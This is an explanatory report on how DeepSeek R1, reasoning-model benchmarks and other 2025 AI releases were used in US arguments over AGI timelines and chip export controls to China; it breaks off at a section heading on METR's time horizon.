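# How AI Releases of 2025 Were Used in US Arguments over AGI Timelines and Chip Exports to China

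## The camps, the chips and the 2025 releases

During 2025, officials, executives and analysts in Washington drew on three AI developments to argue about the sale of American chips to China. In January a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Through the year several companies improved reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5, and many users found it a smaller step than they had expected. Some people took these developments to mean that AI would soon match humans at most intellectual work, while others thought they showed that progress was levelling off. People used both readings in arguments over whether to tighten the limits on chips for China or to sell American AI as widely as possible.

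### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ in how capable it must be. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025) defines it as an AI that does almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, described something similar without using the term. They wrote that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to finish computer work that takes people months or years.

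A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is most useful when given as the probability of AGI by a given date, because "likely by 2027" could mean 55% or 95%.

Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development. In a 1993 essay, the author Vernor Vinge described machines becoming good enough to design better machines, which design better ones still. In the version that TIME attributes to today's AI companies, a developer builds an AI as capable as a human software engineer, runs a million copies of it and gets a decade's progress almost overnight. A country whose companies reached that point a few months early might then pull far ahead. Anyone who expects this has a strong reason to care about policies that delay a rival by a few months.

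Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Training produces the model, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. Inference has become more important with reasoning models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, a policy analysis from early 2025, explains that OpenAI's engineers found o1, their first reasoning model, did better when it had more computing time before answering. A chip that is poor for training may therefore still be valuable for inference.

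US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip rules and decides on licences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration mostly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, and BIS began to control advanced chips as a class in October 2022. Since 2023 it has judged a chip largely by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying by eight gives 15,832, the score in Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail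 chip ambitions of China's Huawei*.

The controls now cover some rented computing as well as shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. That is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips.

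### The camps in January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department released the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close US partners could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, with easier terms for approved data centres. The department would by default deny lic… applications for the third tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea. The arguments over this rule largely reflect where people stood before R1 came out.

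The restriction camp wants to keep advanced chips from China to preserve an American lead in compute. Amodei and Pottinger had made its case in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January, and their argument depends on a short timeline. If very powerful AI is likely by 2027 and its gains compound, they argued, whoever advances most in the next four years will be much stronger for decades. Training such AI takes high-end chips, and they thought controls on chipmaking equipment would probably hold China back for years. They asked the incoming administration to keep the controls and close a gap that let Chinese shell companies set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They did not expect those countries to simply turn to Chinese suppliers, because the chips of Huawei, China's leading designer, were much weaker and no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China.

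Others in the camp had different starting points. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites his letter when discussing Chinese chip firms that could still buy American equipment because BIS had not blacklisted them. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, defended the Diffusion Framework on broader grounds. In Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, she discussed national security risks and allies' wish to share in AI's benefits, but gave no date for AGI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took AGI seriously and told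 TIME that in 2022 he had started classified planning for its possible arrival.

The export camp wants American chips and models to hold as much of the world market as possible, and some versions of this position include China's market. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, attacked the Diffusion Framework on the day it was released. In a statement that did not mention AGI, he argued that American influence grows when the rest of the world builds on American technology, and that the rule would weaken US competitiveness while restricting hardware already common in gaming computers.

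In December 2024 Trump chose two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, to work on AI in the White House, and they became the camp's best-known voices in government. Sacks's position was less clear at first. TIME quotes him as saying in January 2025 that no American should accept a world in which China outcompetes the US in AI, a statement either camp could have agreed with. Later Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, campaigned for H200 sales to China, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

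A looser group of analysts considers adoption, the use of AI across the economy, at least as important as the race to build the most capable model. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) covers two who wanted the US to invest at least as heavily in adoption as in AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution presented a fuller version of the argument to Moolenaar's committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) granted that the US would have a decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered, but argued that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products such as robots.

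These camps overlap a good deal. Chan supports controls on cutting-edge chips. Rhodium Group infers that one aim of the Diffusion Framework was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative, which is close to what the export camp wants. The Trump administration has both restricted and promoted exports. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in spring 2025, announced the end of the Diffusion Framework in May, promoted exports of American AI to allies in its July AI Action Plan, and approved H20 sales to China that summer.

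"Diffusion" has two meanings in these arguments. Economists use it for the spread of a technology through use, while export-led diffusion is the spread of American AI abroad through sales. The Diffusion Framework rationed the chips that those sales depend on, so Nvidia could consistently favour export-led diffusion and oppose the framework.

### The chips

Nvidia has several times designed chips to fit just under US export limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has then tightened those limits.

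- The H800 is a version of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, with a slower link between chips. DeepSeek used it. BIS brought it under control in late 2023, and Nvidia has discontinued it.
- The H20 has far less processing power than the H100, but its 96 gigabytes of fast memory make it good value for some inference work. It has needed a licence for China since spring 2025, and BIS has approved sales since that summer.
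- The H200 has the H100's processing power with more and faster memory. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts it at over six times the processing power of the H20. Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell it to China case by case.
- Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200. The B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*. Trump declined to allow its sale, and a House committee has since approved a bill to ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, as Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports.

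Performance per chip can mislead, because a buyer can link many weaker chips together. Khan and colleagues therefore compare performance per dollar. They estimate that the H200 delivers 70% as much per dollar as the B300, the leading Blackwell chip, for typical training work, and that a Chinese company with free access to H200s could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money.

Few H200s reached China in the months after Washington allowed their sale. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell them in exchange for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its presumption of denial (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026), under a rule that Mayer Brown (2026)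 dates from 15 January. By mid-March BIS had issued a first licence, which two senior Democrats criticised (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats*, 2026). In July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

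Beijing was limiting imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

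### Four questions that people merged

A new model can be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, how far China trails, how much progress depends on chips, and how quickly people are adopting AI. Evidence on one question may not settle the others. Chan judged in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind, while downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. McGuire argues that chips are the one part of AI in which the US has a clear advantage, and notes that DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint when it released V3.2 in December 2025.

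DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and run it. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, R1 would have been just as capable, as close to OpenAI's model and as dependent on chips. The only difference would have been that reasoning models spread more slowly. Rhodium Group similarly argued that R1 lowered the barrier to using such models but did not reduce the demand for compute, because developers would put any savings into building bigger models.

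People in the debate often ignored these distinctions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for less regulation. R1 was decent evidence about the size of the lead, but little evidence about whether regulation was shrinking it. Some people concluded from R1's efficiency that chip controls were no longer useful, while Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered even more.

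Timelines matter to chip policy mainly because the effects of export controls change over time. Chan thinks controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's own chip industry in the longer run. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 will give most weight to the early delay, since Chinese chipmakers would have little time to catch up. If AGI is twenty years off, the later effect could matter more. People can also support controls without any view on AGI, for example to keep advanced chips from China's military.

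### Calendar, January 2025 to early December 2026

| Date | Release or decision |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Commerce Department releases the AI Diffusion Framework |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the reasoning model o3 |
| Spring 2025 | US government requires a licence for H20 sales to China |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department announces the end of the Diffusion Framework |
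| July 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| July–August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales to China, with 15% of proceeds due to the government |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Trump administration decides against selling a Blackwell chip to China |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek releases V3.2 |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump administration announces that it will allow H200 sales to China |
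| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences takes effect |
| 21 January 2026 | House committee approves a bill on congressional review of chip sales |
| By mid-March 2026 | BIS issues the first H200 licence for China |
| August 2026 | First H200s arrive under Chinese import licences |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect and formally removes most of the Diffusion Framework |

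## DeepSeek R1's training costs as evidence about chip controls

After DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, many commentators repeated that it had cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek had published that figure the month before, but for V3, the general-purpose language model from which it built R1. With R1, the company released a second model, R1-Zero, and a paper on how it had trained both, but gave no costs for either. It disclosed those costs only in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the paper.

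### What the $6 million paid for

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This greatly reduces the computing needed for training, which depends mainly on the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. It calculates the cost by multiplying the chip hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The costs for R1 come from the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which uses the same rental price.

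| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3, R1-Zero and R1** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

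DeepSeek's engineers stated plainly that the V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The earlier research included one of V3's main techniques, a way to compress the model's working memory of a text, which took a whole team several months to develop, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. V3's post-training also used output from an early R1-series model, and the V3 accounts don't list the cost of training that model.

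Owning the chips costs much more than renting them for two months. Amodei put the price of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would be worth around $41 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 such chips, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. They put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at $944 million. Allen (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House committee that April, that their estimates rest on anonymous industry sources. Even if the true figures are half as large, it makes no sense to compare V3's $5.6 million with the whole budget of an American AI company.

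The narrower claim about the final training run is credible. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model of V3's size and design, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) fairly compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many, and performed no better. American developers later reached figures similar to DeepSeek's. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

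R1's own training stages added $294,000, about 5% of V3's cost. CTV News described this as the first estimate of R1's training cost that DeepSeek had released, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that it came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory work, including experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 used because the amount would have revealed a larger stock of chips. The September figure, if correct, is evidence against that. It is more plausible because MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported spending a similar amount, $530,000, on the equivalent stage of its M1 model.

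DeepSeek also charged users about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, and some people took this as evidence that it had trained R1 cheaply. But a model's price also depends on the seller's margin and the cost of running the model. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to win customers, and noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier to little attention.

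### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by roughly $600 billion. Fortune (2025) also reported steep falls in the shares of Broadcom, a chip designer, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and ASML, which supplies TSMC with machines.

The fall in Nvidia's share price is weak evidence about whether the controls were holding China back. Investors may have sold because they thought AI would need fewer chips, because they expected Washington to tighten the rules on sales to China, or because others were selling, and the price alone doesn't show which. If investors were right that good models need fewer chips, China could more easily get enough of them by smuggling, but American companies could also do more with the chips they had.

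The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the cost figures. DeepSeek had published V3's costs a month before R1 became famous in late January. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US. Allen thought the coverage was out of proportion to the technical achievement, and attributed it partly to users seeing a model's reasoning written out for the first time. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning.

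Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling. The price of using AI chips is a more direct sign of demand for them, and Patel and colleagues reported the same week that DeepSeek's models were pushing up prices for H100s and H200s. Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered by March, but the recovery is no better as evidence about export controls than the fall was.

### The argument that controls backfired

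Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fall, argued that the controls may speed up the progress they were supposed to slow. According to the essay, export rules left Chinese engineers with far less computing power than their American counterparts, which pushed them to look for ways to use fewer chips, and DeepSeek's engineers found some. The essay also predicted that China would eventually make leading chips of its own and would then have both the chips and the efficient methods. It made this argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims proving accurate, and recommended that the US try to outrun China through investment and light regulation.

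The claim about the final run holds up, so the argument depends on whether scarcity caused the efficiency. Some evidence suggests it did. V3's engineers put much of their effort into overcoming the H800's main weakness, its slow link to other chips. They wrote a scheduling method that keeps each chip calculating while data travels between chips. Allen, drawing on the analyst Ben Thompson, observed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are what one would want when those links are slow. Supporters of the controls also conceded part of the point.

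But scarcity can also hold research back, which Brookings did not consider. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, replied that a lab short of chips can run fewer experiments and cannot scale up the ideas that work. It also argued that American companies constantly work on efficiency too, and that if a shortage of computing really produced better research, poorly funded start-ups would lead the field. This last argument goes too far, because scarcity could encourage useful work without making up for everything else a start-up lacks. Still, the argument that the controls backfired requires that DeepSeek gained more from the chip shortage than it lost, and nobody can observe how it would have done with all the chips it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was chip bans, not money, but he would have had reason to say so whether or not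 the shortage had helped overall.

DeepSeek's publication of its methods also counts against the argument. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any published improvement almost at once, and a technique that both sides have does not help China catch up. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that hardware controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier. That conclusion matters to anyone who had expected the controls to do so, but Amodei had not. He doubted that anyone designed them to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China.

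### The argument that controls matter more

Amodei published his essay on the same day as Brookings. His case for stronger controls has six steps:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls several-fold every year, so V3's low cost was ordinary.
2. Developers spend the savings on more capable models.
3. Efficient methods spread, and American companies can apply them to more chips.
4. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
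5. Such AI can help to build its successors, so the country that has it first may turn a short lead into a lasting one.
6. Only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.

A day later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) made much the same case and called 2025 to 2027 a likely turning point. It argued by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable. That holds only if people respond by driving a great deal more. Evidence from early 2025, including the rising price of H100s, suggested that demand for AI computing would grow in this way.

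V3's costs are evidence for the first step, and Amodei gave enough numbers to check it. He guessed that costs fall about fourfold a year. RAND estimated that better methods halve the computing needed every eight months and that better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years, which together also cut costs fourfold a year. Much of that drop comes from new hardware, however, and DeepSeek trained V3 on a variant of a 2022 chip. Better methods alone would cut costs about 2.8-fold a year.

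Amodei then compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He reasoned that normal progress would have made a model of Sonnet's quality three to four times cheaper to train by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of two, an estimate he thought generous to V3, and concluded that a training cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal. But he also said that DeepSeek trained V3 only seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling for V3's lower quality. V3 would be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million, but Amodei said only that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $45 million, V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend, and his statement that it was "on-trend at best" was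 too dismissive. His main point still holds, because no plausible cost for Sonnet makes V3 a sudden break from earlier progress.

V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 far exceeds the 1.8-fold saving that Amodei's rate would predict for the five months between Llama's release in July 2024 and V3's in December. Most of the difference comes from Llama's design, which uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, 10.9 times as many as V3 uses. Llama was an unusually expensive way to reach its level of ability, so it is a poor guide to what the most efficient American labs could do.

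Other estimates of the gap between DeepSeek and the American labs roughly match Amodei's seven to ten months. Allen judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American ones of summer 2024. Patel and colleagues noted that V3 beat GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The gap was shorter for reasoning models, since OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months before R1. Amodei explained that this kind of training was so new that small sums still bought large gains, and he expected that to end quickly. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a Hugging Face community article, disputed his comparison, arguing that the Sonnet that clearly beat V3 at coding was an updated version, which Anthropic released in October 2024. On coding, then, Amodei had compared V3 with a model only about two months older.

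### Two labs that share an efficiency gain

The third step is easier to judge with an example. To explain how ability grows with spending, Amodei imagined that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 20 percentage points, so a method that makes computing go four times as far adds about 12. Suppose that one lab can spend $100 million and another $10 million:

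| | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both labs have it | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Only the smaller lab has it | 60% | 52% | 8 points |

When both labs have the method, the gap between them stays the same. Efficiency alone therefore makes the larger stock of chips neither less useful, as some critics of the controls supposed, nor more useful, as Amodei's conclusion requires. The effect of efficiency depends on what people want the models for. Before, only the larger lab could supply a model that solves half the tasks, and neither could supply one that solves 70%. Now both labs can reach half, but only the larger can reach 70%. Someone who cares mostly about widespread everyday uses will notice that the smaller lab has become good enough, while someone who thinks the greatest power lies at the frontier will notice that only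 the larger lab has reached the new level.

The backfire argument depends on the case in the last row. The smaller lab narrows the gap only while it keeps the method to itself, and it would have to be ten times as efficient as the larger lab to catch up.

Under the same assumptions, with costs falling fourfold a year, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power reaches the rival's present level after about 20 months. A lab with between a third and a half needs six to ten months. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of the major American labs', so his figures for the chips and the delay are consistent. Both are his own estimates, though, and a company's total stock is only a rough guide to what it spends on one model. By this calculation, keeping China to a tenth of America's computing power would delay it by less than two years. That delay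 is decisive only if something very important happens in the meantime, which is why his argument depends so heavily on the fifth step.

V3 and R1 could not show whether Amodei was right that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called those years "made up dates" and offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that such AI would not exist by the end of 2027. He also disputed the need for millions of chips, suggesting that hundreds or even dozens might be enough with the right software. If he were right, no realistic export control could keep such AI from China. Marcus and *Anthropic CEO* both pointed out that Amodei's company stood to benefit from his conclusions. This conflict of interest is a reason to check his undisclosed figures, but it does not affect his arithmetic.

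### The argument that the controls needed redesign

Lin and Heim agreed with Amodei that efficiency gains are routine, but they focused more on how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. The H800s were legal because of a mistake in the first rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the link between chips. Allen told Congress that officials had assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one limit. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow the link without reducing their processing power. It sold these chips as the A800, and the H800 was the equivalent version of the H100.

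Allen's sources say officials understood the problem by December 2022, and RAND says they understood it by November. They did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of that month, although it did not say how much came from these chips. There was also a delay in restricting high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. News of a planned ban came out in July 2024, but the ban did not follow until December, so Chinese companies had months to stockpile the memory.

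Lin and Heim argued that banning the H800 sooner would have made V3 harder to train, because DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. On that basis, training V3 on 2,048 chips would have taken a little over a year instead of about eight weeks, and finishing in eight weeks would have required nearly 14,000 chips. That would have been a serious burden, but it might not have stopped DeepSeek, which had or would soon have 30,000 H20s, according to the SemiAnalysis figures Allen cites. So an earlier ban on the H800 alone would probably have raised the cost of V3 without preventing it. RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation both wanted the H20 restricted too, and the government restricted it that spring. The Foundation also called for controls on remote access to chips through the cloud, under a bill that had passed the House the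 year before but stalled in the Senate.

DeepSeek may have obtained some of its chips illegally. The US has never allowed sales of the H100 to China, yet SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 of them. Allen noted that a company with smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them, but he also thought V3's design was strong evidence that DeepSeek had at least used many H800s. If smuggled H100s did matter, the problem was with enforcement more than with the wording of the rules.

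Supporters of the controls also argued that the rules had not yet had time to work. The Foundation for American Innovation observed that a new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, so most of the effect of the October 2023 rules was still to come. Rhodium Group reported that officials expected the gap to show as Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China. This is a fair reason not to treat V3 as a test of the current rules, but supporters could use the same argument to explain away almost any Chinese success unless they say when the effect should appear. Amodei partly did this by predicting that DeepSeek would fall much further behind in chips with the next generation of computing clusters.

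Of the three arguments, RAND's follows most closely from what people knew about DeepSeek. The dates of the rules and purchases show that the early controls had gaps and that DeepSeek benefited from them, but not whether closing the gaps was worth the cost to American companies.

### R1-Zero

Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 "much less interesting", and he did not mention R1-Zero. On the same day, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) argued that R1-Zero was the most important thing DeepSeek had released. ARC Prize runs a competition based on puzzles meant to be unfamiliar to AI models.

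Developers had commonly taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions that people had written or checked. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such solutions. It gave the base version of V3 problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded correct answers and the use of a set format, but did not judge the reasoning itself. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to go back and check its work.

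R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese and was weak outside subjects with checkable answers. DeepSeek made R1 by adding human-like examples and further training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the Nature version of the paper, reports that R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the mathematics exam, at 79.8%, and lower on a test of graduate-level science. On a test of answering everyday requests, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero 24.7. On ARC Prize's puzzles the two were almost level, with 15.8% for R1 and 14% for R1-Zero.

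ARC Prize concluded that developers no longer needed people to write out the reasoning for problems with checkable answers. If that is right, developers can improve models by spending more on computing, without waiting for experts to produce examples. Amodei's essay described R1 as essentially a copy of o1 and did not address this point, which is a real weakness. American labs may have already found the same method and kept it private, but outsiders could not tell.

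Leaving human examples out of R1-Zero's training does not help the case against chip controls. Replacing human work with computing makes chips more valuable, and ARC Prize expected demand for computing to rise. R1-Zero gave people some reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and coding. It was weaker evidence about AGI, because most intellectual work has no program that can check the answers, and ARC Prize thought broader reasoning still required human examples.

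### How much R1 should have changed people's minds

R1 was strongest as evidence about how far China trailed. It showed that at least one Chinese lab was months behind the American leaders, rather than years as some people had assumed. Anyone could download the model and test it, so this finding did not depend on trusting DeepSeek's accounts. In April 2026, Kyle Chan estimated the gap at several months or more, which suggests that R1 was not an isolated case.

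DeepSeek's low training costs were moderate evidence about the speed of progress. People who already expected costs to fall about fourfold a year had little reason to revise their timelines because of V3. The low cost of R1's reasoning training was more surprising, especially to anyone who had thought that only a company with OpenAI's budget could build something like o1.

R1 was also relevant to adoption, more because of its open weights and low price than its training cost. By September 2025, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model. Downloads measure use imperfectly, but they mattered to the argument about American influence abroad. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Amodei's essay never mentioned the open weights.

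R1 was weak evidence about how far AI progress depends on chips, the question people most often used it to answer. Both sides of the debate over chip controls could explain an efficient model from a lab with a few tens of thousands of chips, many of them bought legally. DeepSeek's later attempts to train models on Huawei's chips are a better test, because by then it could no longer rely on the gaps in the early export rules.

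## Reasoning-model test results as evidence of fast progress

Test scores rose steeply through 2025 as companies released a series of reasoning models, including R1. People who expected AGI within a few years relied on these scores more than on DeepSeek's training costs, because the scores bear directly on how fast AI is advancing. But most of the scores came from problems whose answers a computer can check, and people disagreed about how much they indicated about AI's ability to do other kinds of work.

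### How a reasoning model learns

To build a reasoning model, developers start with an ordinary language model, which has learned to predict text, and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. R1-Zero learned from groups of 16 attempts at the same problem, which differed because the model chose its words partly at random. In a simplified version of its training, a program scores each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one 0. The training software then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

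If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score is the same and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Since training scores only the answers, it reinforces whatever habits tend to produce right ones, such as checking work or trying a second method.

These habits explain why more computing at answer time helps. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can't solve a long problem in one step. Writing out intermediate results lets it spread the work over thousands of tokens and detect mistakes. A developer can also run a model several times. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem and a program can check the answers, ten independent attempts raise the chance to 89%.

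In practice, repeated attempts help less than this because a model tends to fail at the same problems each time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates regularly. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so extra attempts could help only with the rest.

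### From o1 to the Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released o3 in April 2025. It said it had used about ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1, both in reinforcement learning and when answering questions, and that performance was still improving. OpenAI reported scores of 74% for o1 and 92% for o3 on the American school mathematics exam that DeepSeek also used.

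Reasoning models also failed in different ways from earlier ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's main paper on the subject, examined 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in only two. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which it did in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-4. However, o1's failures came from harder tasks.

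In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each system solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached silver level, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. The 2025 systems read the problems in English and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit.

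The Olympiad asks for full proofs, which are harder to grade automatically than a single number, so its results gave some evidence beyond the exam scores that the training could work on answers that are less easy to check. But Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI cautioned against reading much into the medals, because that year's questions were fairly easy. Neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest.

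### METR's time horizon

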